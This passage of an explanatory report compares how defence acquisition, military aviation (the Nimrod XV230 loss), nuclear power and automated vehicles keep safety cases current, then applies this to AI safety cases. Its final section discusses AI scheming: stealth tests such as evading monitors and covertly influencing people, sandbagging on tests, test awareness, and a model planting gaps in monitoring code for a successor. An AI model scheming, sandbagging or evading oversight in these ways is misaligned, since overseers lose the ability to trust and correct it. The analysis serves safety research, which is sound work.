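GAO does not blame an outdated threat estimate for any of them. It mainly blames weak planning, in which programs commit money before they understand the design, adopt optimistic schedules and treat spending as a sign of progress. Immature technology is another common problem. GAO's July assessment looked at 40 programs that entered a faster process, meant to take five years, between 2018 and 2025, and found that 18 started with immature technologies.

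Six examples of waste are not a representative sample. GAO mostly looks at cost, delay and whether a program delivers something usable, so its examples might not include a weapon that arrived on time but was designed for the wrong threat. The evidence needed to identify such a weapon would often be classified.

Immature technology delays a program, and the delay makes its threat estimate older. GAO calls the current pace "a recipe for delivering yesterday's solutions to tomorrow's threats". Outdated estimates probably cause fewer cancellations and cost overruns than poor management does, but poor management makes outdated estimates more likely.

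### Threat reports and critical intelligence parameters

The Pentagon has tried to keep estimates current by giving each major program its own threat report and by watching for specific changes in enemy capabilities.

GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2016) found that the older reports often ran to several hundred pages, took up to nine months to produce and arrived after officials had approved the weapon's requirements. Program managers used them mainly to meet a requirement before the next review. DIA judged that as much as 80 percent of their content was repetitive.

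The replacement is the Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) report. Each report combines relevant modules from a library of about 300, on subjects such as air-to-air missiles and electronic warfare. Each module includes projections for the next 20 years. When analysts update a module, the change is immediately available to every program that uses it. In a pilot, DIA produced a VOLT report for a surveillance aircraft in three months.

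In its *Intelligence Support to the Adaptive Acquisition Framework (ISTAAF) Guidebook* (2021), the Pentagon's Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment describes a steering group of program staff, intelligence analysts and testers that identifies the weapon's most important performance requirements and the threats to them. An intelligence centre writes the report, and DIA validates it for the largest programs.

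The steering group also reviews the program's critical intelligence parameters. Each of these names an enemy capability and a value beyond which it could seriously undermine the weapon. For a gun that can hit helicopters up to 4 kilometres away, one parameter might be the range of enemy helicopter missiles, with a value of 4 kilometres. The process then works as follows:

1. The program manager sets the parameter, with help from the program's intelligence analyst.
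2. The program sends it to an intelligence centre as a formal request.
3. The centre monitors the enemy capability and reports important developments.
4. If the capability passes the set value, the centre declares a breach and notifies the offices affected.
5. Intelligence and program staff review which of the weapon's requirements depended on the old value.
6. The department can then revise the requirements, upgrade the weapon in stages or start a new program.

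This arrangement is better than what most safety requirements have, because the assumption is stated as a number and someone outside the program checks whether it still holds. Regulators could do the same for AI by naming a model capability that would trigger a review.

The mechanism has two weaknesses even when everyone follows it. First, the program manager, who has an interest in keeping the program going, sets the value and could choose one that the enemy is unlikely to reach. The steering group provides some protection against this. The second weakness is harder to protect against. A new kind of weapon that nobody has named may defeat the system without crossing any of the set values, so regular reviews of the whole threat report are still necessary.

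The Army also would have learned little about the Sergeant York from a parameter. If the AT-6 outranged the gun in 1977, the parameter would have been breached before anyone built a prototype. A formal breach might still have forced the Army to explain why it was buying a gun at all.

### What the 2025 reforms changed

In a November 2025 memorandum, the defence secretary abolished the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the Pentagon's process for approving weapon requirements, and told each military department to review its own process within 90 days. In another memorandum that month, he ordered an overhaul of acquisition to deliver weapons faster.

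GAO's June 2026 report describes both memoranda but does not mention VOLT reports or critical intelligence parameters, so it is unclear whether either survived. Much of the work did not depend on the abolished system, since program managers set the parameters, intelligence centres monitored them, and a separate 2020 Pentagon instruction covered intelligence support to programs.

But the old system had an important check. Before approving a requirements document, the Joint Staff had to certify that the threats it described were still valid, as GAO explained in 2016. The review after a breach also compared the new threat with requirements the system had approved. The military departments could take over both jobs, but they would be checking the threats to their own weapons.

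The move to faster programs may matter more than the abolition. Under the 2021 guidebook, a VOLT report is mandatory for programs that follow the traditional process and for those on the Pentagon's testing oversight list. Other programs in the five-year process get one only if analysts have time to produce it. As more programs use that process, fewer may get a validated threat report. Programs that finish within five years also have less need for the report, because the threat has less time to change, but the programs that started with immature technologies may well take longer.

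### Scarce analysts and no duty to stop

Someone has to monitor every threat parameter. According to GAO, the armed services had 386 positions for intelligence support to weapons programs in July 2016, including 243 in the Air Force and 11 in the Marine Corps. The Pentagon had 80 major programs at the time, so there were fewer than five positions per program on average, and some of the staff were engineers or clerks.

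Training also varied by service. The Air Force required special courses, the Army offered an optional one, and the Navy had no formal service-wide training. GAO recommended a common certification, and the Defense Department agreed.

The shortage apparently continued. In 2021 the guidebook still called the defence intelligence organisations "task-saturated", and suggested that programs without an official threat report use an unvalidated one from their own analysts. Using an unvalidated report is reasonable if the alternative is no report, but it lacks the independent check that was also missing at the Missile Defense Agency. Adding parameters without adding analysts would probably lengthen the queue. The Pentagon hopes to automate some of the monitoring by making threat data machine-readable.

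The guidebook says a breach should inform later decisions, but it sets no deadline for those decisions and does not require anyone to suspend work. The public does not know how often programs continue after a breach, because the Pentagon keeps even its examples of parameters on a classified network.

Continuing production can be the right choice. A weapon that the newest enemy missile can defeat may still be much better than the one it replaces, and the Army argued in 1985 that 263 Sergeant Yorks would be an effective force. But that case shows how hard it is to judge a breach fairly once production has begun. The fixed prices officials had were going to expire, suppliers had half-finished parts, and the Army wanted the gun. A program manager who receives a breach notice at that stage has strong reasons to keep building and promise an upgrade later.

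The commercial companies that GAO recommends as models reassess each product and its users' needs at least every six months, and they release most of the money only after the design has been shown to work. Changing plans is therefore cheaper, because the company has spent less when it discovers that an assumption was wrong.

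## How have aviation and nuclear power kept long-lived safety cases current, or failed to?

Aircraft and nuclear plants stay in service for decades, so their safety cases have to stay accurate for just as long. In one well-documented failure, the safety case for a British Nimrod aircraft lost in 2006 did not match the actual aircraft. Nuclear operators try to prevent such mismatches by re-examining each plant about every ten years. Developers of automated vehicles use a newer method and monitor individual claims in the safety case while the vehicles are in use.

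### How the Nimrod became a fire hazard

The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force (RAF) flew from 1969. On 2 September 2006 the oldest Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the inquiry and published his findings in the UK government's *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

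The review's summary, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints, traces the accident to three changes in the design:

- **About 1969.** Hawker Siddeley, the manufacturer, fitted a cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried hot air from one engine to start another. According to SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, it ran through the bottom of a bay, close to fuel pipes.
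- **About 1979.** British Aerospace added an air-conditioning unit that drew on the duct. The duct was now hot for much of each flight and not just when an engine was starting.
- **About 1989.** British Aerospace fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in the air. Fuel could now overflow from a valve ahead of the bay, run back along the fuselage and seep in through the joints.

The first change put a possible ignition source near fuel, the second kept it hot in flight, and the third created a new way for fuel to reach it. An engineer who checked only the refuelling equipment could easily have missed the danger, because it also depended on a pipe from 20 years earlier and an air-conditioning unit from ten years earlier.

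It is quite possible that nothing on XV230 broke. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* notes that the duct and the overflow valve worked as designed. The RAF's board of inquiry had considered a leaking fuel-pipe coupling as likely as an overflow, but Haddon-Cave, who had further evidence, judged the overflow more likely. If he was right, the fault was in the design, and mechanics could have checked XV230 against its drawings that morning without finding it.

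The RAF also repeatedly extended the Nimrod's retirement date and flew the fleet harder than it had planned, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. If the replacement had not been late, XV230 would probably have left service before September 2006.

### How the safety case was compiled

In September 2002, new regulations made safety cases compulsory for British military aircraft. BAE Systems (formerly British Aerospace) had started work on the Nimrod's safety case in 2001 and carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft completed the third in 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that BAE took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds.

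BAE left 40% of the hazards "open", often with only a vague recommendation for further work, and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire caused by the cross-feed duct, was in both groups. At meetings in 2004, BAE let its customer believe the job was finished and, according to the review's summary, deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them.

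The ministry's team then assessed the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable". Army Technology reported that the head of the team later acknowledged it had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable". He said a higher grade would have been correct and would have led to further action.

The safety case also contained plain errors of fact, which the Military Aviation Authority lists:

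| Subject | Safety case | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Fire protection in the bay | A system to detect and suppress fires | No such system |
| Use of the duct | Only while starting engines | Routine use throughout flight |
| Insulation of the duct | Complete enough to keep the surface cooler than the air inside | Gaps, bare sections and patches in poor condition |
| Leaks from fuel couplings | One in a million flying hours | 30 a year in 1988, and one a fortnight by 2006 |

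The document's leak rate was far lower than the aircraft's actual rate. If the rate was for a whole aircraft, the RAF would have needed about 3,400 Nimrods flying day and night to produce 30 leaks a year. The error is smaller if the rate was for each coupling, but the authority still considers it far too optimistic.

Anyone who flew or repaired Nimrods could probably have corrected the first two errors in a minute. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The full version was available on only one computer terminal, in a BAE office.

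### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave found that those involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They thought the safety case recorded what they already knew, so they saw an open hazard as unfinished paperwork.

Thirty years of flying is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a fleet flies n hours without a particular kind of accident, the accident rate could still be as high as about 3/n per hour, at 95% confidence. If a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a fire of this kind and now flies 10,000 hours a year, its record is consistent with as many as one such fire every ten years.

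The calculation also assumes that the aircraft and its use have stayed the same. The permanent refuelling equipment was fitted in 1989, so earlier flights gave no information about it. If only 30,000 of the 300,000 hours were flown after that change, the record would be consistent with one fire a year.

There had been warnings too. In 1998 an official report on the Nimrod described a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands, and called for managers to watch closely for threats to safety. Haddon-Cave concludes that this did not happen (in the chapter of his review that UKMAMS OBA, an RAF veterans' association, has put online). Nobody was tracking the trend in fuel leaks or analysing past failures of the ducts. The ministry was reorganising at the time and trying to cut its support costs by 20% in five years. In November 2004, a few months before the team completed the safety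 case, the air-conditioning duct on another Nimrod ruptured.

Haddon-Cave was certain that a competent safety case would have prevented the Nimrod accident. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) takes this as support for the method, if people use it well, but also notes criticism, most prominently from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. The Nimrod inquiry cannot settle that dispute. It shows that a careful search would have found the hazard, but such a search might also have succeeded without a safety case. The paper *Safety Cases* still treats it as an open question how researchers could show that safety cases work.

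### What the inquiry recommended

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but to change how it produced them. His main recommendations, which his 2017 speech repeats in full, were to:

- write and maintain them in-house instead of paying industry to do it;
- give front-line operators and maintainers a major part in the work;
- keep a single, concise case for each type of aircraft throughout its life, backed by one register of risks;
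- rename them "risk cases", as a reminder that their purpose is to manage risk and not to assume safety.

He also wanted them to be short, accessible and in proportion to the risk. They would need to provide reasonable confirmation that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", a British legal standard that requires an operator to keep reducing a risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

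Haddon-Cave agreed with two specialists at the University of York, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, on how to handle old aircraft. They advised looking for hazards in how people use and maintain the aircraft now, then deciding which to fix first, rather than reconstructing the safety case that the designers should have written decades earlier.

Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered the new name and rejected it. The deeper problems were also hard to fix. The Military Aviation Authority acknowledges in its manual that aircraft safety cases are still too often a collection of evidence with no clear argument connecting it.

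Earlier criticism of safety cases had not prevented the Nimrod's problems either. Several years before the loss of XV230, Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard that outside consultants wrote too many safety cases. A former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

### Periodic safety reviews of nuclear plants

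Many countries require periodic safety reviews of nuclear plants rather than relying on operators to notice when their safety cases are out of date. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) describes such a review as a comprehensive review of all important aspects of safety, typically carried out every ten years. In Britain, periodic review is a condition of every nuclear site licence.

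A draft of the agency's updated guide, the IAEA's *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*, divides the work into 14 safety factors:

| Area | Safety factors |
|---|---|
| Plant | Design; actual condition; proof that equipment works in the conditions it may face; ageing |
| Safety analysis | Response to a fixed set of accidents; probability of accidents; hazards such as fires and floods |
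| Experience | Safety performance; lessons from operation |
| Management | Organisation and safety culture; operating limits and procedures; human factors; emergency planning |
| Environment | Radiological impact |

Several of these checks would have covered the errors in the Nimrod's safety case. For instance, a check of actual condition should reveal damaged insulation, and a check of operating procedures should reveal a duct in constant use.

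The operator compares the plant with the latest safety standards, including those introduced after it opened, and so may find shortfalls even if the plant still meets every condition of its original licence. This is the main difference from an ordinary inspection, which would pass such a plant.

The draft justifies the ten-year interval by listing ten changes that are likely to occur within that time. Standards and scientific knowledge move on, equipment ages, and experienced staff leave. Towns and factories may grow up nearby. Modifications can also add up to a problem that none of them would cause alone, as on the Nimrod. With a longer interval, important problems could go unnoticed, and the operator could lose the knowledge of the people who did the last review.

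The process then works as follows:

1. The operator agrees with the regulator on the scope of the review and the standards to use.
2. It reviews each factor and records where the plant falls short.
3. It assesses the findings together, because small shortfalls in different areas may combine into a serious one.
4. It ranks the shortfalls and draws up a plan of corrective actions and "reasonably practicable" improvements, with dates.

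The operator should finish within three years, and usually faster after its first review.

An old nuclear plant does not have to match a new one in every respect. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for British nuclear inspectors, asks operators to identify each departure from good practice and show that correcting it would be grossly disproportionate. The burden of proof is on the operator, but an operator with a good argument can leave a known shortfall in place.

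### Do the reviews change anything?

France provides some evidence that periodic reviews lead to safety improvements. In February 2021 its nuclear regulator allowed the 32 oldest reactors to run beyond 40 years on condition that their operator, EDF, made major safety improvements as part of their fourth periodic review. Regulators may find it easier to demand expensive work when an operator needs their permission to keep running than at a review halfway through a licence.

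British experience is less encouraging. In its guide for inspectors, the Office for Nuclear Regulation tells them to expect safety cases that don't match the plant's actual state or don't consider the combined effect of modifications. Periodic reviews are supposed to correct both faults. The regulator also warns that some operators move problems into an action plan with uncertain dates, or use impressive calculations based on poor data to justify doing nothing. The guide gives no indication of how common these faults are.

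A ten-year gap between reviews can also delay corrections. Suppose a standard changes just after an operator has settled which standards its review will use. The next review starts ten years later and may take three years, so the operator might not formally identify the shortfall until 13 years after the change, and might correct it even later. Routine inspections and special reviews after major accidents should catch the most urgent problems sooner. But the British guide notes that operators usually consider incidents as part of a long-term review, and says they should feed lessons into the current safety case more directly.

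Some countries instead assess new standards and incidents as they arise. The IAEA accepts this if the work is as thorough as a periodic review, and notes that it lets operators make improvements steadily rather than in a large program every ten years. But separate assessments may miss a hazard like the Nimrod's, which came from the interaction of old and new equipment.

Reviews on any schedule risk becoming repetitive. Kelly warned in 2008 that safety cases can become routine through reuse, and that people should worry when all the safety cases in an industry start to look the same. A plant's fourth or fifth review could become routine in the same way, especially if staff start from the previous report and change the dates. Comparing the plant with current standards helps, since new standards cover issues that the old report did not address.

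### Indicators tied to claims

When reviews are ten years apart, a claim can become false long before the next one. Developers of automated vehicles can detect some false claims sooner with safety performance indicators, which are part of UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the developer has evidence that the claim is false.

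An overall accident rate gives much less information. A rise in crashes shows that the vehicles have become more dangerous, but not whether the cause is the brakes, the sensors or a new kind of road. It also reveals the problem only after crashes have happened.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should write the safety argument while they develop the vehicle, and keep monitoring and updating the argument after release. Its example is a vehicle that leaves its operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions it was designed for).

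In an invented example, a company runs driverless shuttles that must stop safely when heavy rain begins. Its safety case includes the claim that they fail to do so at most once in 1,000 times. As an indicator of whether the claim holds, the company uses weather radar to find 5,000 occasions when heavy rain reached a shuttle, and counts the failures.

If the claim is true, it should expect no more than five failures. Chance alone will sometimes produce six or seven, so the company sets the threshold at ten. The probability of reaching the threshold is approximately:

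P(10 or more) = 1 − Σ e<sup>−m</sup> m<sup>i</sup> / i!, summed from i = 0 to 9

Here m is the expected number of failures.

| True failure rate | Expected failures | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000, as claimed | 5 | 3% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 10 | 54% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 15 | 93% |

The indicator rarely gives a false alarm and nearly always detects a threefold increase, but it misses a twofold increase almost half the time. A lower threshold would detect more twofold increases but also give more false alarms.

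Suppose the company counts 12 failures. The claim about stopping depends on two narrower claims, that the sensor detects heavy rain and that the shuttle brakes correctly once it does. The records show that the sensor missed the rain in 11 of the 12 cases, so the claim about the sensor has failed, but there is little evidence against the claim about braking. The company can keep the shuttles in the depot when rain is likely, replace the sensor and revise the part of the safety case about the sensor.

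The radar is essential to this because those 11 failures would not appear in the data if the company counted only the rain that its shuttles had detected.

A similar indicator would have immediately shown that the leak rate in the Nimrod safety case was wrong. The safety case estimated one leak per million flying hours, but this was contradicted by maintenance records from 1988, 13 years before work on the safety case began. No indicator would have revealed that fuel could overflow during refuelling, because the safety case contained no claim about it. Like the Pentagon's critical intelligence parameters, indicators cover only the things that somebody has thought to write down.

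### Why long intervals can work

Nuclear operators can wait ten years between full reviews partly because a plant changes slowly. Its design stays the same unless the operator modifies it, and the operator records modifications. Engineers also understand how radiation and heat weaken steel, so they can estimate how much a component will deteriorate before the next review and inspect it in the meantime.

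Operators of younger nuclear plants can also learn from ageing problems found in older plants of the same type. By August 2024, about 68% of the world's operating nuclear plants had run for more than 30 years and 33% for more than 40, according to the IAEA (2024).

In civil aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline each make their own safety argument. The Military Aviation Authority attributes the success of this arrangement to the stable and well-understood conditions in which airliners fly. Military aircraft change roles more often. The Nimrod, for example, had a long operating history and its physics was well understood, but its equipment and missions had changed, and nobody had checked whether that history still applied. Developers of AI models can rely even less on conditions being stable and well understood.

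## How long does a safety case for an AI model stay valid?

A safety case for an AI model may stay valid for only a few months, whereas nuclear operators typically re-examine theirs every ten years. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for one of its models and expected it to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months. Anthropic published assessments of its own models in October 2025, February 2026 and August 2026. Even these intervals may be too long, because both companies' arguments depend heavily on what their models cannot yet do.

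### DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme

A model schemes if it secretly pursues goals that conflict with its developer's intentions. DeepMind made an inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming that even if the model had such goals, it could not cause severe harm by scheming while people used it inside the company. DeepMind did not try to show that the model had no such goals, which would have been harder.

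The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Stealth is a model's ability to act without being noticed by the people and software that oversee it. Situational awareness is its ability to know facts about itself and the setting it runs in, use them to reach a goal, and look for more.

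DeepMind supported the first premise partly by comparing AI models with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same. For situational awareness, DeepMind cited what it called expert consensus.

The second premise relies on 16 tests. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe them and their results:

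| Capability | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | Subvert a task, then remove the traces | Weak performance |
| Stealth | Phrase forbidden content so that a monitor misses it | Weak performance |
| Stealth | Break rules strategically over a long task | Weak performance |
| Stealth | Evade oversight | Weak evidence against DeepMind's claim |
| Stealth | Influence a person's decision without being noticed | Models succeeded 35–56% of the time |
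| Situational awareness | Notice that a configuration file blocks the task, and change it (nine tests) | Models mostly failed |
| Situational awareness | Repair a broken tool, or find information in logs (two tests) | Models mostly failed |

DeepMind concluded that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming.

### What the external reviewers found

Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had backgrounds in safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance, and some had never worked on a safety case before.

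The review team used Assurance 2.0, a method for setting out a case as claims, arguments and evidence. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", doubts that would undermine a claim if correct. Each member first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then modelled the system, worked out how it could cause harm and weighed the evidence. It also wrote three counter-cases to argue that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion.

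The reviewers' objections to the scope were mostly about missing definitions. DeepMind did not define severe harm, so they used their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which had about 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether the case covered only the model or also the tools, memory and software around it. Nor was it clear to them whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had published it as research.

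The reviewers also rejected the first premise, because a single accepted change can cause severe harm without stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

These examples are weaker than they look because both were accidents and Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike case shows that ordinary oversight can let a disastrous change through, which DeepMind's comparison with employees assumes won't happen. A misaligned model could therefore cause a disaster with a single change that looked like an honest mistake.

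A deeper objection is that DeepMind mainly tested the model alone, while the software around a model can supply part of what it lacks. Prompts and stored memory can include details of where the model is running, so it needs less awareness of its own. An agent can also chain many small actions that each look innocent, which reduces the stealth it needs.

The reviewers thought the 11 situational awareness tests amounted to about three distinct ones, since nine involved the same trick with a configuration file. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. Overall, the reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model did badly at these particular tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use.

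They also doubted that any set of behavioural tests could be enough. For systems that could cause severe harm, safety engineers typically want failure probabilities of around one in a billion. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about three billion failure-free trials under conditions that resemble real use.

DeepMind's recorded part in the review was small. Mary Phuong, who co-wrote the safety case, clarified its main claim before the project started, and the company had a chance to comment on a draft. The review does not report any reply from DeepMind to its objections. But DeepMind had already raised ten of the 20 defeaters that the reviewers list. It had warned, for example, that models may work too fast for human overseers and that its human baselines were few and noisy. It still expected the case to hold in the near future, but it did not estimate how much risk these doubts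 left.

The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the case and said its gaps reflected the state of the field. They judged it by the standard for a release decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant it as research, but their criticism of how long the case stays valid applies either way.

### Developers are building the missing capabilities

DeepMind's four-month limit was informal, and the company did not connect it to anything measurable. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro described a similar rule. If a model stays below an alert threshold, set lower than the dangerous level of capability, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular test will not reach the dangerous level.

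The reviewers want developers to state how long a safety case is valid and to justify that period. They ask for three things in particular:

- **Triggers for a new assessment,** such as a model update, a jump in capability or a wider release.
- **Monitoring,** so that near misses and odd behaviour in use lead to changes in the case.
- **Explicit limits,** which say for which model version, setting and level of capability the case holds.

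The second of these resembles the safety performance indicators that developers of automated vehicles use. The main difficulty with AI is that the developer is deliberately improving abilities that can invalidate the safety case. Situational awareness helps an agent complete tasks without constant instructions. Stealth draws on planning and creativity, which customers want for other reasons, and deception draws on the ability to work out what another person believes, which is useful even in a chatbot. A nuclear reactor vessel also weakens over time, but this is a side effect of radiation rather than something the plant's operator is trying to achieve.

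An inability argument is therefore likely to expire sooner the more a company succeeds in making its models more capable. The company also has good information about when the case will expire, because it knows what its next model is meant to do. A developer that expects its next agent to work unsupervised for a week should not assume that the agent will know as little about its surroundings as the last one.

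The tests may not show that the safety case is no longer valid. As the reviewers note, a model that becomes stealthy enough will defeat tests designed to detect stealth. A developer would then see the same reassuring results before and after the change. DeepMind did not describe a way to tell when its tests had stopped working.

Some consequences of using a model also outlast its safety case. The reviewers describe a misaligned model that helps write monitoring software and leaves small gaps in it, which a more capable successor exploits months or years later. They rate this scenario's plausibility as low to moderate, but rising as models write more safety-critical code. If this happened, the first model's safety case could look correct for its full four months because the harm would come later.

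External review also takes up much of the available time. A three-month review of a case that lasts four months leaves one month to use the findings. This review appeared in April 2026, almost a year after the safety case. A team with full access could work faster, and the reviewers say they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. Even so, AI developers would probably have to involve reviewers before a model is finished.

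### How evidence decays when the model stays the same

A safety case can also become outdated even if the model's weights do not change. One reason is that a model's failure on a test shows only that it did not succeed with the prompts and tools it had at the time.

If a model completes a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, testers who allow ten attempts will see no success about 90% of the time, and may conclude that the model cannot do the task. If someone later builds a tool that makes 300 attempts and keeps any that work, the same model will succeed about 95% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. The safety-case sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a buffer for this kind of improvement, but DeepMind only acknowledged the possibility.

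Wider access has a similar effect. Barrett and colleagues expect teams to start with low-risk work and then give the model more freedom as they come to trust it. An engineer might turn off permission requests because they are annoying, or lend the agent an account with more access than it needs. Most of the situational awareness tests also covered a single session, whereas an agent with memory can accumulate information over many. None of these changes would affect the model's test scores.

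A supplier may also update its model without telling the companies that build products on it, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A product's safety case would then describe a model that is no longer in use, even though the company that built the product had changed nothing.

Benchmarks become less useful as they saturate, meaning that models approach the highest possible score. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives the example of Lab-Bench, a biology benchmark released in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% at correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% scored by human experts with internet access. A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, but its developer can no longer use the test to argue that it is safe. Saturation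 therefore matters most when a developer tries to renew a safety case for a new model.

The same thing has since happened with much harder tests. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgement partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

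By September, METR was relying mainly on evidence from the developer. Its preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1 used scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, all from Anthropic, along with background information on earlier models. METR (2026) ran only a few of its own tests, over ten working days. An inability argument is less independent when the outside evaluator has no test hard enough to check it.

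Perhaps the most serious problem for this kind of evidence is that models can suspect they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not show that the results were wrong, because the model may have considered the possibility without acting on it.

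Test awareness also creates a circular problem for DeepMind's argument. A model might do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and a model with good situational awareness is more likely to realise that it should. Poor results on the awareness tests could therefore mean that the model lacks awareness or that it has enough to hide it. DeepMind acknowledged this limitation but did not rule out sandbagging.

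New knowledge about test awareness can also weaken old safety cases. If researchers find a better way to detect when a model suspects it is being tested, and discover that a model released last year did, its old results become less convincing even though the model hasn't changed.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's assessments show how an inability argument weakens over several generations of models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk from misaligned actions by the company's released models as very low but not fully negligible. By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating one step, to low.

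Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument on misalignment with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which is close to DeepMind's premise about stealth. But Anthropic adds claims about the models' goals and about safeguards such as monitoring, so its case does not depend on inability alone. Anthropic also says that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

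METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

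This review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that METR's own conclusions did not change. Still, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, so the review's criticisms are probably not too harsh.

If METR is right, the low rating is weak evidence about later models. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has dangerous goals, a 1% chance that it could carry them out against ordinary oversight, and a 20% chance that additional safeguards would fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives a 0.01% chance of disaster. If a later model is the same except that it has a 50% chance of being able to carry out such goals, the risk rises fiftyfold, to 0.5%. To return the risk to 0.01%, the developer would need safeguards that fail once in 250 times instead of once in five.

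Developers therefore need a different argument ready before the inability argument fails. Transformer describes the main alternative, which is to show that the countermeasures around a capable model prevent it from causing harm. In control evaluations, people look for strategies a hostile model could use to get past those countermeasures, and testers check whether the model can carry them out. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research compares this to a bank that assumes some of its tellers are dishonest and takes precautions.

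Around the start of 2025, Shlegeris predicted in the same article that inability arguments would fail over the next year. For scheming, that was too early, since METR still relied mainly on models' limited capabilities in October 2026. The control arguments that would replace inability arguments are not ready either, because they depend on monitoring, which Taylor and colleagues found is getting harder. The extra time has helped only to the extent that developers used it to improve their safeguards.

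Anthropic's report also covers the risk that models automate research and development, which could speed up AI progress beyond anyone's control. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the earlier February 2026 edition, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low.

For the August edition, METR had much more access to non-public information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. The review came out 16 weeks after 15 July, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 in the meantime. If an early warning takes four months to confirm,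 the whole period for which DeepMind expected its safety case to hold will have passed.

### Proposals for keeping a case up to date

In established industries, engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system, and maintain it until the system is scrapped. Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for frontier AI are mostly arguments that a finished model is safe to release. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their design as well as tests at the end.

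UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that capabilities have advanced faster than several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A safety case that a company writes just before release would miss these earlier risks. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues listed when and how to update a safety case after release as an open research question.

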